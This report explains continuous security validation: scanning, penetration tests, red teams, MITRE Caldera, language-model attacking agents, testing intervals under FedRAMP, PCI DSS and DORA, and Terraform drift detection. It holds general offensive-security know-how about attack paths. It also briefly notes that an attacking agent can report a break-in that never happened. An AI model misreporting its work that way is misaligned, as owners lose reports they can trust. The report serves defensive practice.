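# Continuous security validation with AI agents that simulate attackers

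## What continuous security validation is

Continuous security validation is the practice of attacking an organisation's own computer systems, with its permission, throughout the year to learn whether its defences work. The usual alternative is an annual test. Suppose a company hires testers every March to try to break in and report what they find, then makes repairs. The following week, an engineer loosens a firewall rule so that a supplier can reach one server from outside, and nobody tightens it again. The report is now out of date, and no authorised tester will try the open rule until the next March, though an attacker might.

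In practice, "continuous" validation means many separate tests, each triggered by a schedule or a change in the systems. Automation makes such frequent testing possible. Early automation used scripts that replayed known attacks, and since about 2023 language models have been used to plan attacks and carry them out. In this report, a weakness is a software flaw, a misconfiguration or an excessive permission that an attacker could use. A finding is a tester's report of a weakness, and it may be wrong.

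### What the owner learns from each kind of test

Owners run a vulnerability scan to learn which known weaknesses their machines might have. The scanner identifies the operating system and main programs on each machine and looks them up in a database. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that scanners often report weaknesses that do not exist. It also warns that scanners rate each weakness separately, so several "low" ratings can leave the owner falsely confident, even though minor weaknesses may together give an attacker a way to something valuable.

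A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. It shows whether an attacker can get in and how far they can go. The testers agree rules with the system's owner, gather information and attack, then use the access they gain to gather more information and attack again. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish this from scanning, which checks only that a weakness may exist, whereas a tester exploits the weakness to prove it is real. Penetration testing takes skilled labour and can damage the system, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but never remove.

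Red teaming tests whether defenders would notice and stop a real adversary. NIST's *red team* glossary entry, an official US definition, describes a group authorized to imitate a possible adversary's attacks in order to show both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. Red teams usually work in secret. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), which draws on Happe and Cito's interviews with professional testers, describes red-team campaigns as undercover operations against a whole company. The attackers often begin outside the company's network by deceiving staff, and they try to avoid detection. Red teaming overlaps with penetration testing, which, according to the NIST manual, can also measure the defenders' ability to detect an attack.

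With breach and attack simulation, software replays a fixed library of known attack techniques, and the owner learns which of them the defences stop or detect. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, describe its purpose as checking how much the detection tools cover. The result is a pass or a fail for each attack scenario, according to *HAVE* (2026). That gives breadth, but no estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed against a particular machine. (*HAVE* proposes a tool to supply that estimate, so it has a reason to stress the gap.)

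Drift monitoring software compares the running configuration with the baseline, which is the configuration the owner approved, and reports any difference without carrying out an attack. It could report the loosened firewall rule soon after the engineer saved it, but it could not determine whether the rule lets an outsider reach anything valuable.

| Method | What it tests | How often | What counts as proof |
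|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | Each machine, against a database of known weaknesses | On a schedule | A match in the database, which may be a false alarm |
| Penetration testing | Whether weaknesses, alone or in combination, let an attacker in | Often once a year | A successful break-in and a record of its steps |
| Red teaming | The whole organisation, including its defenders, against an adversary with a goal | Seldom, because of the cost | The team reaches its goal, or the defenders catch it |
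| Breach and attack simulation | Defences, against a library of known techniques | On a schedule or on demand | A pass or fail for each scenario |
| Drift monitoring | The running configuration, against the baseline | Continuously or at short intervals | A difference between the two, whether harmful or not |

The testing methods that give the strongest proof that an attack would work run least often. Continuous security validation is largely an attempt to get the kind of proof a penetration tester provides about as often as a vulnerability scanner runs.

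### From hand-run tests to Caldera

Applebaum, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation*, gave three reasons why organisations could not use red teams consistently: cost, the shortage of expertise, and the difficulty of repeating a test. Repetition matters because an owner who has improved the defences wants to know whether the improvement worked. If the second attack differs from the first, a better result may only mean that the testers performed less well.

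The researchers worked at MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that also maintains ATT&CK, the catalogue on which most automated testing relies. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a public knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, based on observations of real attacks. *SoK*, a survey of open-source attack emulators by Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues (2020), explains its vocabulary with one example. An attacker wants malicious software to survive a restart; that goal, persistence, is the tactic. Creating a scheduled task is a technique, and the exact Windows command is a procedure. The current version dates from October 2026, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers ordinary company networks. The same release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the catalogue's record of campaigns.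 ATT&CK gives the makers of testing tools a list to work through and buyers a way to compare coverage, but it can include only what people have already seen attackers do.

Real intrusions combine techniques into an attack path, a chain of steps from a starting point to something valuable, with each step made possible by the one before. With the loosened rule, the path might run from the exposed server to a password left on it, and then to the customer database on another machine. The last step is an example of lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine or account to another inside the network. Damodaran and Rowe (2025), in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)*, treat a path as one route through an attack graph, a machine-readable plan in which routes can split and rejoin. Depending on the junction where routes rejoin, the attack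 needs either one or both of them to have succeeded.

MITRE's attempt to automate this became Caldera, a program that imitates an attacker already inside the network. MITRE's *Testing Your Network Defenses by Imitating Malicious Adversaries* dates the start of development to 2015, and MITRE later released a version as free, open-source software. The slides in *CALDERA* (Applebaum and Miller, 2017) show how its method changed. In the first version, programmers linked each action by hand to the actions that could follow it. Adding a technique meant redoing those links, and the program was so predictable that defenders could easily spot it.

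In the later version, the programmers labelled each action with what must be true before it can happen and what will be true afterwards. For instance, copying a file to a second machine requires a connection to that machine's shared folder, which requires a password, and collecting the password requires administrator control of the first machine. The program can work out this sequence from the labels, so nobody has to write it down. At each turn it updates its record of the network, lists the actions whose conditions hold, builds plans that begin with each of them, scores the plans, carries out the first action of the best one and starts again. A plan's score is a weighted sum of rewards for its actions: 100 for getting data out of the network, 50 for collecting passwords, 5 for copying a file and 1 for anything else. Applebaum and Miller acknowledged that the program plans as if the result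 of each action were known in advance, when in fact a machine may hold very useful passwords or none at all.

Other emulators followed, including Atomic Red Team from the security company Red Canary, and in 2020 Zilberman and colleagues compared eleven open-source ones. They concluded that emulators make red teams more productive and reduce the expertise a test requires, but do not replace human testers. They also noted that some emulators ran only after the owner had switched off the antivirus software, so they could not be used to test it. Caldera is still in use. MITRE's *Caldera* code page describes it as an active research project, and one of its standard plug-ins adds Atomic Red Team's techniques.

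Damodaran and Rowe distinguish two aims that these tools had served. One is to reproduce a known group's documented attacks as faithfully as possible, which is useful for training and for comparing defensive products. The other is to imitate an unknown adversary who will use whatever works, in effect automating the penetration test. Fixed scripts suit the first aim well but the second badly. Yin (2026) argues in *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI* that static tests also go out of date quickly as attackers adapt.

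### Attacking agents

A planner like Caldera's can combine only the actions that someone has described to it. A language model starts with broad knowledge of software and attacks, and it can read the output of an unfamiliar program and write a suitable command. In the earliest systems, the model could only advise. PentestGPT, for example, proposed the next step, and a person typed the commands and relayed the results (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*).

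By their account, the model becomes an agent once it has tools, feedback from the system it is acting on, and a memory that lasts through the test. An attacking agent is therefore a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out an authorised attack with little or no human direction. The model receives a goal and chooses a command. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next command. The scaffold also supplies the tools and instructions, stores what the model has learned so far, and may divide the work among several sub-agents, such as one that plans and others that execute. Its design can greatly affect performance. When Frydman and colleagues built agents to write repairs, a team of specialised agents succeeded about four times as often as a single agent with the same model and tools.

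Research on such systems has grown fast. He et al. found 81 papers that met their criteria, of which 2 dated from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026 alone. The designs moved from text-only advisers to single agents with tools, then to groups of agents, and most recently to models trained by reinforcement learning, which are rewarded when a program verifies that an attack worked. Some of the trained models have found previously undocumented attack strategies, which a fixed library of known attacks could not have included.

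Companies use the agents too. Amazon has an internal system, Autonomous Threat Analysis, in which one group of agents looks for weaknesses and another works out how to deal with them, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Techzine's *Amazon deploys specialized AI agents against cyber threats* adds that the defending agents check whether the existing detection responds and search for better rules when it misses an attack. Amazon says the system can test more than 200 attack methods in 90 minutes, but this figure doesn't show how many weaknesses the tests uncovered. Amazon also sells a testing agent to its cloud customers. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps*, the agent attacks an application and also analyses its source code and design documents, which an outside attacker would seldom have.

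MITRE wanted automation to make tests repeatable, but agents lose some of that repeatability because a model may take a different route each time. Frydman and colleagues used a scripted attacker for this reason, so that the attack stayed constant and any change in the result came from the repair. Fixed attack libraries are therefore still used alongside agents, sometimes in the same product.

### Adversarial exposure validation

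Buyers will probably see these tools called "adversarial exposure validation", a term used by Gartner, a research firm whose product categories influence what companies buy. The firm's review site, Gartner Peer Insights, applies the term to technologies that deliver "consistent, continuous and automated evidence of the feasibility of an attack". The category replaces two older ones, one for breach and attack simulation and one for automated penetration testing and red teaming. A press release from Pentera, which sells such a product, dates the merger to Gartner's 2024 *Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, one of the firm's yearly reviews of emerging technologies.

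The merger makes sense because both older kinds of product execute attacks and report the results, but the owner learns different things from each. According to Hadrian, another seller, breach and attack simulation tried known techniques against detection controls, while automated penetration testing looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A system can therefore score perfectly in a breach and attack simulation and still have an exploitable weakness that no technique in the simulation's library tries. Gartner's definition is looser still, since it includes products that model the outcome of an attack as well as those that measure it. Even Cymulate, a vendor, concedes that one could accuse Gartner of adding to the confusion in the market. A buyer learns little from the label, so the questions in the table above are still the ones to ask.

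Much of the writing on continuous security validation comes from companies that sell it. Help Net Security's *Picus puts AI agents on the offensive with autonomous pentesting*, a product announcement from November 2026, is typical. It states that most organisations test once a year, without citing a survey, and that even a monthly test leaves a company untested on the other 29 days. How much that gap matters depends on how much changes during those days. The announcement is more informative about the product, which lets customers either leave every step to the agent or, where they need predictable behaviour, confine it to a library of pre-tested techniques.

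### The whole loop

In 2017 Applebaum and Miller drew the process as a cycle: emulate an adversary, examine what happened, improve the defences, and repeat. The current version has more steps and uses more software at each one. A change to the system or a schedule triggers a test. In the case of the loosened firewall rule, drift monitoring detects that the rule no longer matches the baseline and starts an attack on whatever the rule has exposed. One or more agents try to get from the exposed server to something valuable, staying within the systems and techniques the owner has authorised. If they report success, a separate check verifies the finding, because a language model can describe a break-in that never happened. Somebody then checks whether the attack raised an alert and whether anyone acted on it. The engineers tighten the rule and remove the stray password. Finally, the same attack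 runs again to show that it now fails, and ordinary traffic is tested in case the repair has cut off the supplier who needed access in the first place.

There is no settled view on how much of this should run without a person. Frydman and colleagues have software write the repairs and test them on a replica of the network, but they leave installation on the live network to people. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advertises a service called Continuum that finds and validates risks and also remedies them, "within the guardrails you define".

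## How the interval between tests affects exposure

A weakness is open to attack from when it appears until someone repairs it. This period, called the exposure, is the time until a test finds the weakness plus the time the repair takes. Testing more often shortens only the first part.

### The expected time to detection

Suppose an owner runs a test every T days and a weakness appears at a random moment between two tests. On average, the next test comes half an interval later, after T/2 days. That test may miss the weakness. Let p be the chance that any one test finds it, and assume the chance is the same each time, whatever happened in earlier tests. The average number of tests needed is then 1/p, so a test that finds the weakness half the time needs two attempts on average. The first attempt comes after T/2 days and each further one T days later, which gives:

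mean time to detection = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If the repair takes R days, the mean exposure is T(1/p − 1/2) + R. The values below are for skilled people who test once a year and find 80% of weaknesses, and for an automated tester that finds only 30% on each run. The values of p and R are illustrative.

| Interval between tests | Chance of finding the weakness per test | Mean days to detection | Mean exposure if repair takes 30 days |
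|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.8 | 274 | 304 |
| A week | 0.3 | 20 | 50 |
| A day | 0.3 | 3 | 33 |

The weaker tester finds the weakness about eight months sooner because it makes many more attempts. Even a perfect annual test would take 183 days on average to find it. A weekly tester would do as well as the skilled people if it found only about one weakness in forty on each run. This is the best argument for frequent automated testing, and it doesn't depend on the automation being as good as a person.

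Going from weekly to daily tests reduces exposure much less. Seven times as many tests cut it from about 50 days to 33, because most of what remains is repair time. The owner could save the same 17 days by keeping the weekly test and cutting repair time from 30 days to 13. If daily testing produces more findings than the engineers can handle, repairs will slow down and exposure will fall by less.

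Some weaknesses also take longer than average to detect. The annual test misses one weakness in five on the first attempt, leaving it undetected for more than a year. With the weekly test, about 3% remain undetected after ten attempts.

### Weaknesses that last only a few days

Some weaknesses disappear before anyone finds them. For example, an engineer may open a firewall rule on Friday for a supplier's weekend work and close it on Monday. If a weakness lasts d days, and d is shorter than T, at most one test can take place while it exists. The chance that one does is d/T, and the chance that it also finds the weakness is p·d/T. For a weakness that lasts three days, the chance of finding it is 0.7% with the annual test and 13% with the weekly one.

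Daily testing makes a large difference here. Three tests fall within the three days, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The finding may well arrive too late to shorten the exposure, since the engineer was going to close the rule anyway. But it still gives the owner reason to check whether anyone got in over the weekend, and to find the supplier a safer way to connect. An owner whose engineers often make temporary exceptions therefore has more reason to test daily than one whose systems rarely change.

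### When repetition does not help

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that every test has the same chance of success. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) makes a similar assumption in its economic model of security work before software is released. It treats each repeated review or test as being as effective as the last, but acknowledges that this often isn't so.

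A tester with p = 0.3 might have a 30% chance of finding any given weakness, or it might find the same 30% of weaknesses every time and never find the rest. A single test would give the same score in both cases, but in the second case, repeating it on an unchanged system reveals nothing new. Running the tester several times against the same set of known weaknesses can show which case applies. If every run finds the same weaknesses, which is likely with a fixed library of attacks, more runs won't help. Repetition can help an attacking agent more because its route can vary, but it won't reveal a kind of weakness that the agent has no tool to detect.

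A small blind spot can greatly increase the mean time to detection. Suppose the weekly automated tester can never find a fifth of the weaknesses, which are left for the annual human test, but finds the rest at the usual rate of 30% per run. The mean time to detection is then about 71 days instead of 20, and the weaknesses in the blind spot account for more than three-quarters of it. Running the automated tester daily would not find those weaknesses any sooner. This is a good reason to keep the annual human test after buying a weekly automated one, provided the human testers look for different things than the automated tester does.

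### Testing on a clock or after a change

The formula also assumes that weaknesses appear at random moments, but many appear when somebody changes a system. If a company releases new software every Tuesday and tests every Monday, any weakness the release introduces stays open for six days before the first test. Moving the test to Wednesday cuts the wait to one day without adding any tests.

Change-triggered testing starts a test as soon as monitoring software notices a change. If that test finds a weakness with probability p, only a fraction 1 − p of weaknesses must wait for the scheduled tests. With the numbers above, adding change-triggered tests to the weekly schedule cuts the mean time to detection from 20 days to 14. If the skilled testers could also examine every change, the annual figure would fall from 274 days to 55. Testing before the change goes live is better still, because a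 weakness found then has no exposure and is likely to be cheaper to repair. Heitzenrater and colleagues cite a NASA survey of software errors in general, which estimated that repairing an error during testing costs 50 to 177 times as much as repairing it while the requirements are being written, and 100 to 1,000 times as much once the system is in operation.

The number of runs needed for change-triggered testing depends on how often the system changes. Weekly testing takes 52 runs a year regardless of how many changes engineers make. A company that makes twenty changes every working day would need about 5,000 runs a year to test them all, so it has to choose which changes to test, and it will sometimes choose badly. Testing before release also makes engineers wait. A quick test confined to the changed part can miss an attack path that combines the change with an old password on another machine.

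Scheduled tests waste effort on systems that haven't changed, but they can find weaknesses that arise without any change by the owner. A researcher may publish a flaw in software that has been unchanged for years, or an employee's password may leak. Scheduled tests also catch changes that the monitoring missed. Most owners will therefore want both quick tests after important changes and a broader test on a schedule.

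### When a test is worth its price

The arithmetic so far leaves out money. The iterated weakest link, an economic model that Heitzenrater and colleagues describe in detail, includes it. In the model, a defender owns something valuable that an attacker could reach in several ways, some cheaper than others. The attacker knows which way is cheapest, but the defender can only estimate this. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest way still open, if the attack is profitable. The defender can then accept the loss, add a defence or give up the business.

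In one example, the asset is worth 1,000 and earns 50 a round for 25 rounds. A successful attack takes 25 from the defender, and each defence costs 1 a round. The cheapest attack costs the attacker 15, the next 16, and so on, so attacks that cost more than 25 aren't worth making. A defender who knew which attacks were cheapest would do best to pay for 11 defences at the start. A defender who doesn't know may pay to block attacks that nobody would have tried while leaving a cheaper one open.

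A defender can then rationally spend little, wait for an attack and fix whatever weakness the attacker used, provided a single attack isn't catastrophic and adding a defence afterwards is cheap. A penetration test gives the same information without the loss. With the numbers above, a test that reveals the next attack before it happens saves the defender about 25, so it is better than waiting if it costs less than that. A defender who already knows the order learns nothing from the test.

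Böhme helped extend the model to penetration testing in 2010. The extended version treats a test as information the defender can choose to buy. It includes a proof that a defender who starts testing should continue until no remaining attack would be profitable. Testing also raised the return on security spending in almost every case examined.

These results favour testing, but they don't by themselves justify testing indefinitely. The model fixes the list of possible attacks at the start, so testing has nothing left to find once the defender has blocked every profitable one. In a real company, the next software release may open another. The model also has the attacker follow a fixed rule instead of trying to outwit the defender, and it suits losses that the defender can survive. A hospital that could lose its patient records has much less reason to wait and see. For a system that keeps changing,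 the results are best read as support for testing hard after each important change and stopping when further tests no longer reveal anything worthwhile to an attacker.

### What the rules require

Outside rules set the testing interval for many organisations. Some of the most detailed come from FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. A service can be certified through Rev5, which is based on NIST's catalogue of security controls, or through the newer 20x, which relies more on automation.

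During the 20x pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to complete automated validation every 7 days for low-impact services and every 3 days for moderate-impact ones, where "impact" means how much harm a breach could do. Providers had to validate anything that machines could not check at least every 3 months. The Consolidated Rules of June 2026 keep these intervals, but FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records that Classes A to D replaced the impact levels. Mondaq's *Leveling Up What to Know About the New FedRAMP Incident Response Procedures* matches Class B to low impact, C to moderate and D to high. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), 20x providers must check machines every 7 days in Class B and every 3 days in Class C. The rule gives no figure for 20x services in Class D. On the Rev5 route, the same check is due only once a month,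 and it is required in Classes C and D but only recommended in Class B.

The same FedRAMP rules also recommend how often to look for weaknesses, based on how likely a system is to drift from its baseline. A Class C provider should examine systems likely to drift every 14 days, the rest every month, and a representative sample of similar machines every 3 days. In addition to these scheduled tests, it should test samples of anything new or significantly changed. If the process itself breaks down, the provider must treat the failure as a weakness. This is sensible, because if every second weekly test fails to run and nobody notices, T doubles.

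These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritize repairs by risk. In response, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning that most Rev5 providers followed "insufficient" and moved the date up from June 2027. Providers can comply under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which those that still don't comply lose their certification.

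FedRAMP also recommends time limits for addressing a weakness once the provider has evaluated it. In Class C, the limit ranges from 2 days for the most harmful weaknesses that are likely to be exploited and reachable from the internet to 192 days for the least serious. A provider can meet the limit with a temporary measure that reduces the possible harm. With a 3-day interval and p = 0.3, detection takes 8.5 days on average. This is most of the exposure in urgent cases, so frequent tests are worth paying for. When a repair may take 192 days, testing every 3 days instead of every 7 makes little difference.

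PCI DSS 4.0.1, the 2024 version of the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, requires vulnerability scans at least every three months and penetration tests at least every twelve, with both repeated after a significant change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires all but the smallest to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval. In these red-team exercises, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm and work on its live systems.

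| Rules | Routine checks or scans | Attacks by testers |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP 20x, Class B | Every 7 days | One of the permitted ways to find weaknesses, with no interval in the detection rules |
| FedRAMP 20x, Class C | Every 3 days | As for Class B |
| FedRAMP Rev5, Class C | Every month | Penetration testing and red-team exercises are among the controls assessed every year |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Every 3 months and after a significant change | Every 12 months and after a significant change |
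| DORA | Every year for systems behind critical or important functions | Every 3 years for selected firms |

If a red team found a given weakness 80% of the time, testing every three years would take more than two years on average to detect it. DORA's exercise is therefore a poor way to catch new weaknesses, and firms need a faster method for that. The exercise is more useful for showing whether the whole organisation can withstand a capable attacker.

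### Checking a control and simulating an attack

FedRAMP's 3-day rule requires verification and validation, not an attack every three days. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) explains the two terms using a firewall as an example. Verification confirms that the rules to block traffic are in place, and validation confirms that the firewall blocks the traffic. Both concern a control that the provider has already described. An attack simulation starts from the attacker's goal and tries to reach it by any permitted route, including routes that the provider never thought to block.

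The automated checks cover FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators, which are statements of what should be true of a secure service. For example, one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that providers persistently review their systems to limit inbound and outbound traffic. Because such a check looks for a specific fault, its p may be close to 1 for that fault and 0 for everything else. A check that runs every 3 days would detect a loosened firewall rule after a day and a half on average, but it would never find a password left on the server behind the firewall. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require at least two automated methods for each indicator in Class C and at least four in Class D. The extra methods can make a missed fault less likely, but only if they don't all fail in the same way. An independent assessor must also examine every indicator once a year.

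The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same system. Suppose a manager approves the supplier's access and adds the loosened firewall rule to the baseline. Verification passes because the rule matches the approved configuration. Validation passes too, because the firewall lets in the supplier and blocks everyone else. An attacker who has stolen the supplier's password could still go from the exposed server to the customer database, and a simulated attack that starts with that password could show it. Such an attack takes more resources and is riskier than a configuration check, so few owners will run one every three days. They can run the checks that often, and run the attacks on a slower schedule and after changes that open a new way in.

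## Detecting configuration drift

To test a system in response to a change, a security team must first detect the change. Drift monitoring does this by looking for configuration drift, which is any difference between the running system and its baseline. Most drift is harmless, so the team also needs a way to identify the few differences that would help an attacker.

### Baselines written as code

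The comparison needs a baseline that a program can read. Many organisations already have one because they use infrastructure as code, in which engineers write files that declare which servers, networks and permissions should exist, and a tool creates them. The leading tool is HashiCorp's Terraform, with a market share of 62% according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

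Besides the code, Terraform keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages and their settings when it last checked. The cloud has no such central list, so a program has to query each resource separately. Terraform's "plan" command makes these queries and lists the actions that would make the cloud match the code again. The "apply" command carries them out.

### How drift arises

Much of the drift comes from changes that engineers make deliberately. Yang and colleagues learned from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass the code when they are fixing an outage, testing performance settings or adding temporary logging to trace a fault. Using the cloud's web console is much quicker than editing and deploying code. These changes become a problem when nobody copies them back into the code or undoes them.

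Some drift happens without human action. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic software updates, automatic scaling and bugs in the tools that create the resources as causes. For example, a brief fault in the cloud's API may leave a new server without its firewall rules even though Terraform reports success, so the server differs from its baseline from the start.

Drift is probably common, though good figures are scarce. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites an estimate that two-thirds of organisations see it every week, but the estimate comes from Firefly, which sells a product for managing drift.

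A single bad configuration change can expose a lot of data. On 5 December 2019, a change Microsoft made to the network rules of an internal customer support database exposed its records. According to Microsoft's *Access Misconfiguration for Customer Support Database* (2020), engineers corrected the rules on 31 December, after an outside researcher helped uncover the problem. The company found no malicious use. It already had tools to prevent this kind of mistake but had not enabled them for that database.

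### From a difference to a decision

A drift monitor reads the baseline, queries the running system and compares the two attribute by attribute. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* gives an example in which somebody has replaced a server's firewall group, the named set of rules that controls its traffic. The output marks the old group's identifier with a minus sign and the new one's with a plus, and hides 27 unchanged attributes. It doesn't show that the new group allows traffic from the whole internet on port 8080, so the monitor or an engineer has to look up the group's rules to find that out.

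The monitor classifies the difference, then either alerts somebody, restores the baseline or starts a test. Restoring the baseline automatically can do damage. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* describes a program whose memory is set to 128 MB in code. During an outage, an engineer raises it to 512 MB by hand. Later, a colleague who doesn't know this changes the code to 256 MB. Deploying that code would halve the program's memory and might bring the outage back.

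Comparing the old code with the new code would show an increase from 128 to 256. The tool must also read the live value to reveal the problem. AWS (2025) added this three-way comparison to CloudFormation, its infrastructure-as-code service, in November 2025. A security rule needs the same care because the engineer who changed it may have been blocking an attack.

### Polling and event logs

A monitor can compare the whole system with its baseline at intervals, which is called polling, or it can react to the cloud's log of changes. With hourly polling, a change goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. Polling also misses any change that somebody makes and reverses between two polls.

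Polling can also stop without anyone noticing. HashiCorp's *Health* describes scheduled drift checks that pause when the latest Terraform run has failed and resume only after a successful one. A new run also cancels any check in progress. HashiCorp warns that frequent runs may prevent checks altogether, so the parts of a system that change most may get the least monitoring.

Event-driven detection is usually faster. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes between a change and its appearance in the delivered log, but doesn't guarantee it. The log also records temporary changes. The difficulty is the volume of events. In the largest project Yang and colleagues tested, a typical log held about 3,700 events, of which only about eight had changed anything.

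AWS Config, a service that records the settings of cloud resources, can record changes continuously or daily. AWS's *Recording Frequency* recommends continuous recording for immediate detection and daily recording for lower cost and fewer notifications. Daily recording saves only the latest state, and only if it differs from the previously recorded one. If an engineer opens a rule at 9 a.m. and closes it at 5 p.m., the daily record may not show either change.

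An event log can't reveal a server that was misconfigured when it was created, unless something also checks the server against the baseline. The cloud's log also doesn't normally cover software installed inside a server. Owners therefore do best to use events to detect drift quickly and regular full comparisons to catch what the events miss. They should also raise an alarm when either one stops running.

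### Following one widened rule

The supplier's firewall rule illustrates these steps. Suppose the baseline allows remote logins to one server from the company's own network (10.0.0.0/8). The supplier can't say which address it will connect from, so an engineer uses the console to change the permitted source to 0.0.0.0/0. The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed, counting from the left. The change therefore expands the permitted sources from about 16.8 million private addresses to about 4.3 billion, which is every address in IPv4, the older but still common internet addressing system.

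The monitor's difference report would look like this:

| Attribute | Baseline | Running system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Inbound | Inbound | Same |
| Protocol | TCP | TCP | Same |
| Port | 22 (remote login) | 22 (remote login) | Same |
| Permitted source | 10.0.0.0/8 | 0.0.0.0/0 | Changed |

A change to a network rule deserves a high rating, but the table doesn't show whether an outsider could exploit the change. The server may have no public address, or a second firewall may block the traffic, so the monitor passes the change to an attacking agent. The agent gets a starting point outside the company's network, a list of the systems it may interact with, and a goal, such as reading a harmless marker record the owner has placed in the customer database.

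If the agent can't connect at all, something else is protecting the server, and the owner can restore the rule without much urgency. If it connects but can't log in, the server is exposed to anyone who later steals a password or finds a flaw in the login software. If it logs in, finds a stored password and reads the marker record, the owner has at least two urgent repairs to make. To check whether the attack depends on the widened rule, the owner can run it on a copy of the system that still has the old rule. If it succeeds there too, the attacker has another way in.

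A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent may have missed a route that a person would find. If a configuration change is clearly a mistake, the owner should restore the rule at once and run the attack on a copy of the changed system, since waiting for proof prolongs the exposure.

The starting point of the attack matters a great deal. *Security Group Rules*, an article by the makers of the drift detection tool driftctl, who had a product to promote, describes a real example. A team allowed only its web servers' network to reach its customer databases. One member needed to correct a single value and didn't want to go through the secure network, which required a smartcard login. He added the office's internet address to the permitted sources by hand, corrected the value and forgot about the rule.

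Much later, a prospective customer asked for a penetration test. One tester, working from the internet, found nothing, but a second, working from inside the company, got into every customer database within minutes. A drift-triggered attack from an ordinary internet address would also have failed, because the new rule admitted only the office. The attack has to start from an address that the change newly admits.

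The team had run Terraform on a schedule for months after the change, and it had reported nothing. The engineers had declared each firewall rule as a separate object. Terraform confirmed that the declared rule still existed, but it had no declaration to compare with the extra one. It also copied the extra rule into its state file. If the engineers had listed the rules inside the firewall group's own declaration, the next run would have proposed deleting the extra rule.

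This happened with an older version of Terraform's AWS software, but Terraform can still miss such changes. HashiCorp's current documentation separates configuration drift, which contradicts the code, from "state drift", which doesn't, and its scheduled checks detect only configuration drift. In *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user reports the same problem with an added firewall rule, which was missing from the normal plan but appeared when he asked Terraform to compare only its recorded state with the cloud. A tool such as driftctl, which lists everything in the cloud account, can find the rule because it also reports resources that no code declares.

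### Sorting the serious changes from the rest

People will soon ignore a monitor that reports every difference. Bhagvanthakur's tool, tfdrift, sorts Terraform's output into four severity levels according to which setting changed. Changes to network rules and access permissions are Critical. Changes to computing capacity, database versions and storage encryption are High, changes to descriptive labels are Low, and any change without its own rule is Medium.

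To test it, Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in an AWS environment with 847 resources. Eight affected security, 11 were operational, 9 altered labels and 34 came from automatic scaling. Terraform reported all 62. Keeping only the changes rated Critical or High cut the alerts by 73% to 17, which included 7 of the 8 security changes. The paper gives that proportion as 94%, but 7 out of 8 is 87.5%. Ignoring a list of expected changes cut the alerts to 12 without losing another security change.

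Eight cases are too few to establish a detection rate. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 8 extends from about 47% to almost 100%, and Bhagvanthakur calls the result directional. The reduction in alerts depends on the mix of changes, more than half of which were routine scaling. The change that tfdrift missed, which it rated Medium, was to the language version a small cloud program ran on.

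The rules rate a change by which setting changed and ignore the new value, so opening a port to the whole internet gets the same rating as closing it again. tfdrift would also have missed the forgotten database rule, because it relies on Terraform for its comparison.

At first, the tool couldn't scan about 80% of the workspaces, the separate units into which Terraform code is divided, because it was missing the files with their settings. Bhagvanthakur changed the tool to find those files, which raised the success rate from 20% to 85%. The remaining 15% produced no alerts, which an owner could easily mistake for an absence of drift.

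### When the monitoring tools are wrong

Drift detection also fails when the tools that query the system return wrong results. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of a tool that checks whether a server is reachable by contacting an address from a fixed list. If the network later gives that address to another machine, the tool contacts that machine and reports that the original server is healthy.

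The RIVA system has two language-model agents. One reads the specification and decides which property to check, such as whether a server is reachable. The other writes and runs a command to check it. They store each result in a shared history. The first agent may draw a conclusion only when the history holds results from a set number of different tools, normally two. For a firewall rule, one tool could read the rule from the cloud and another could try to connect.

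Abuzakuk and colleagues compared RIVA with a single agent on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents must detect, locate or explain faults put into a cloud application. They imitated a faulty tool by making either the log reader or the metrics reader return nothing. With the faulty tool, accuracy was 27.3% for the single agent and 50.0% for RIVA. With working tools, it was 28.0% for the single agent and 43.8% for RIVA.

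The gain seems to come from the second check. When RIVA required only one tool per property, its accuracy with sound tools was 27.7%, no better than the single agent's, even though it still had two agents. When it required three, accuracy fell to zero, because the benchmark didn't offer three ways to check the same property and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

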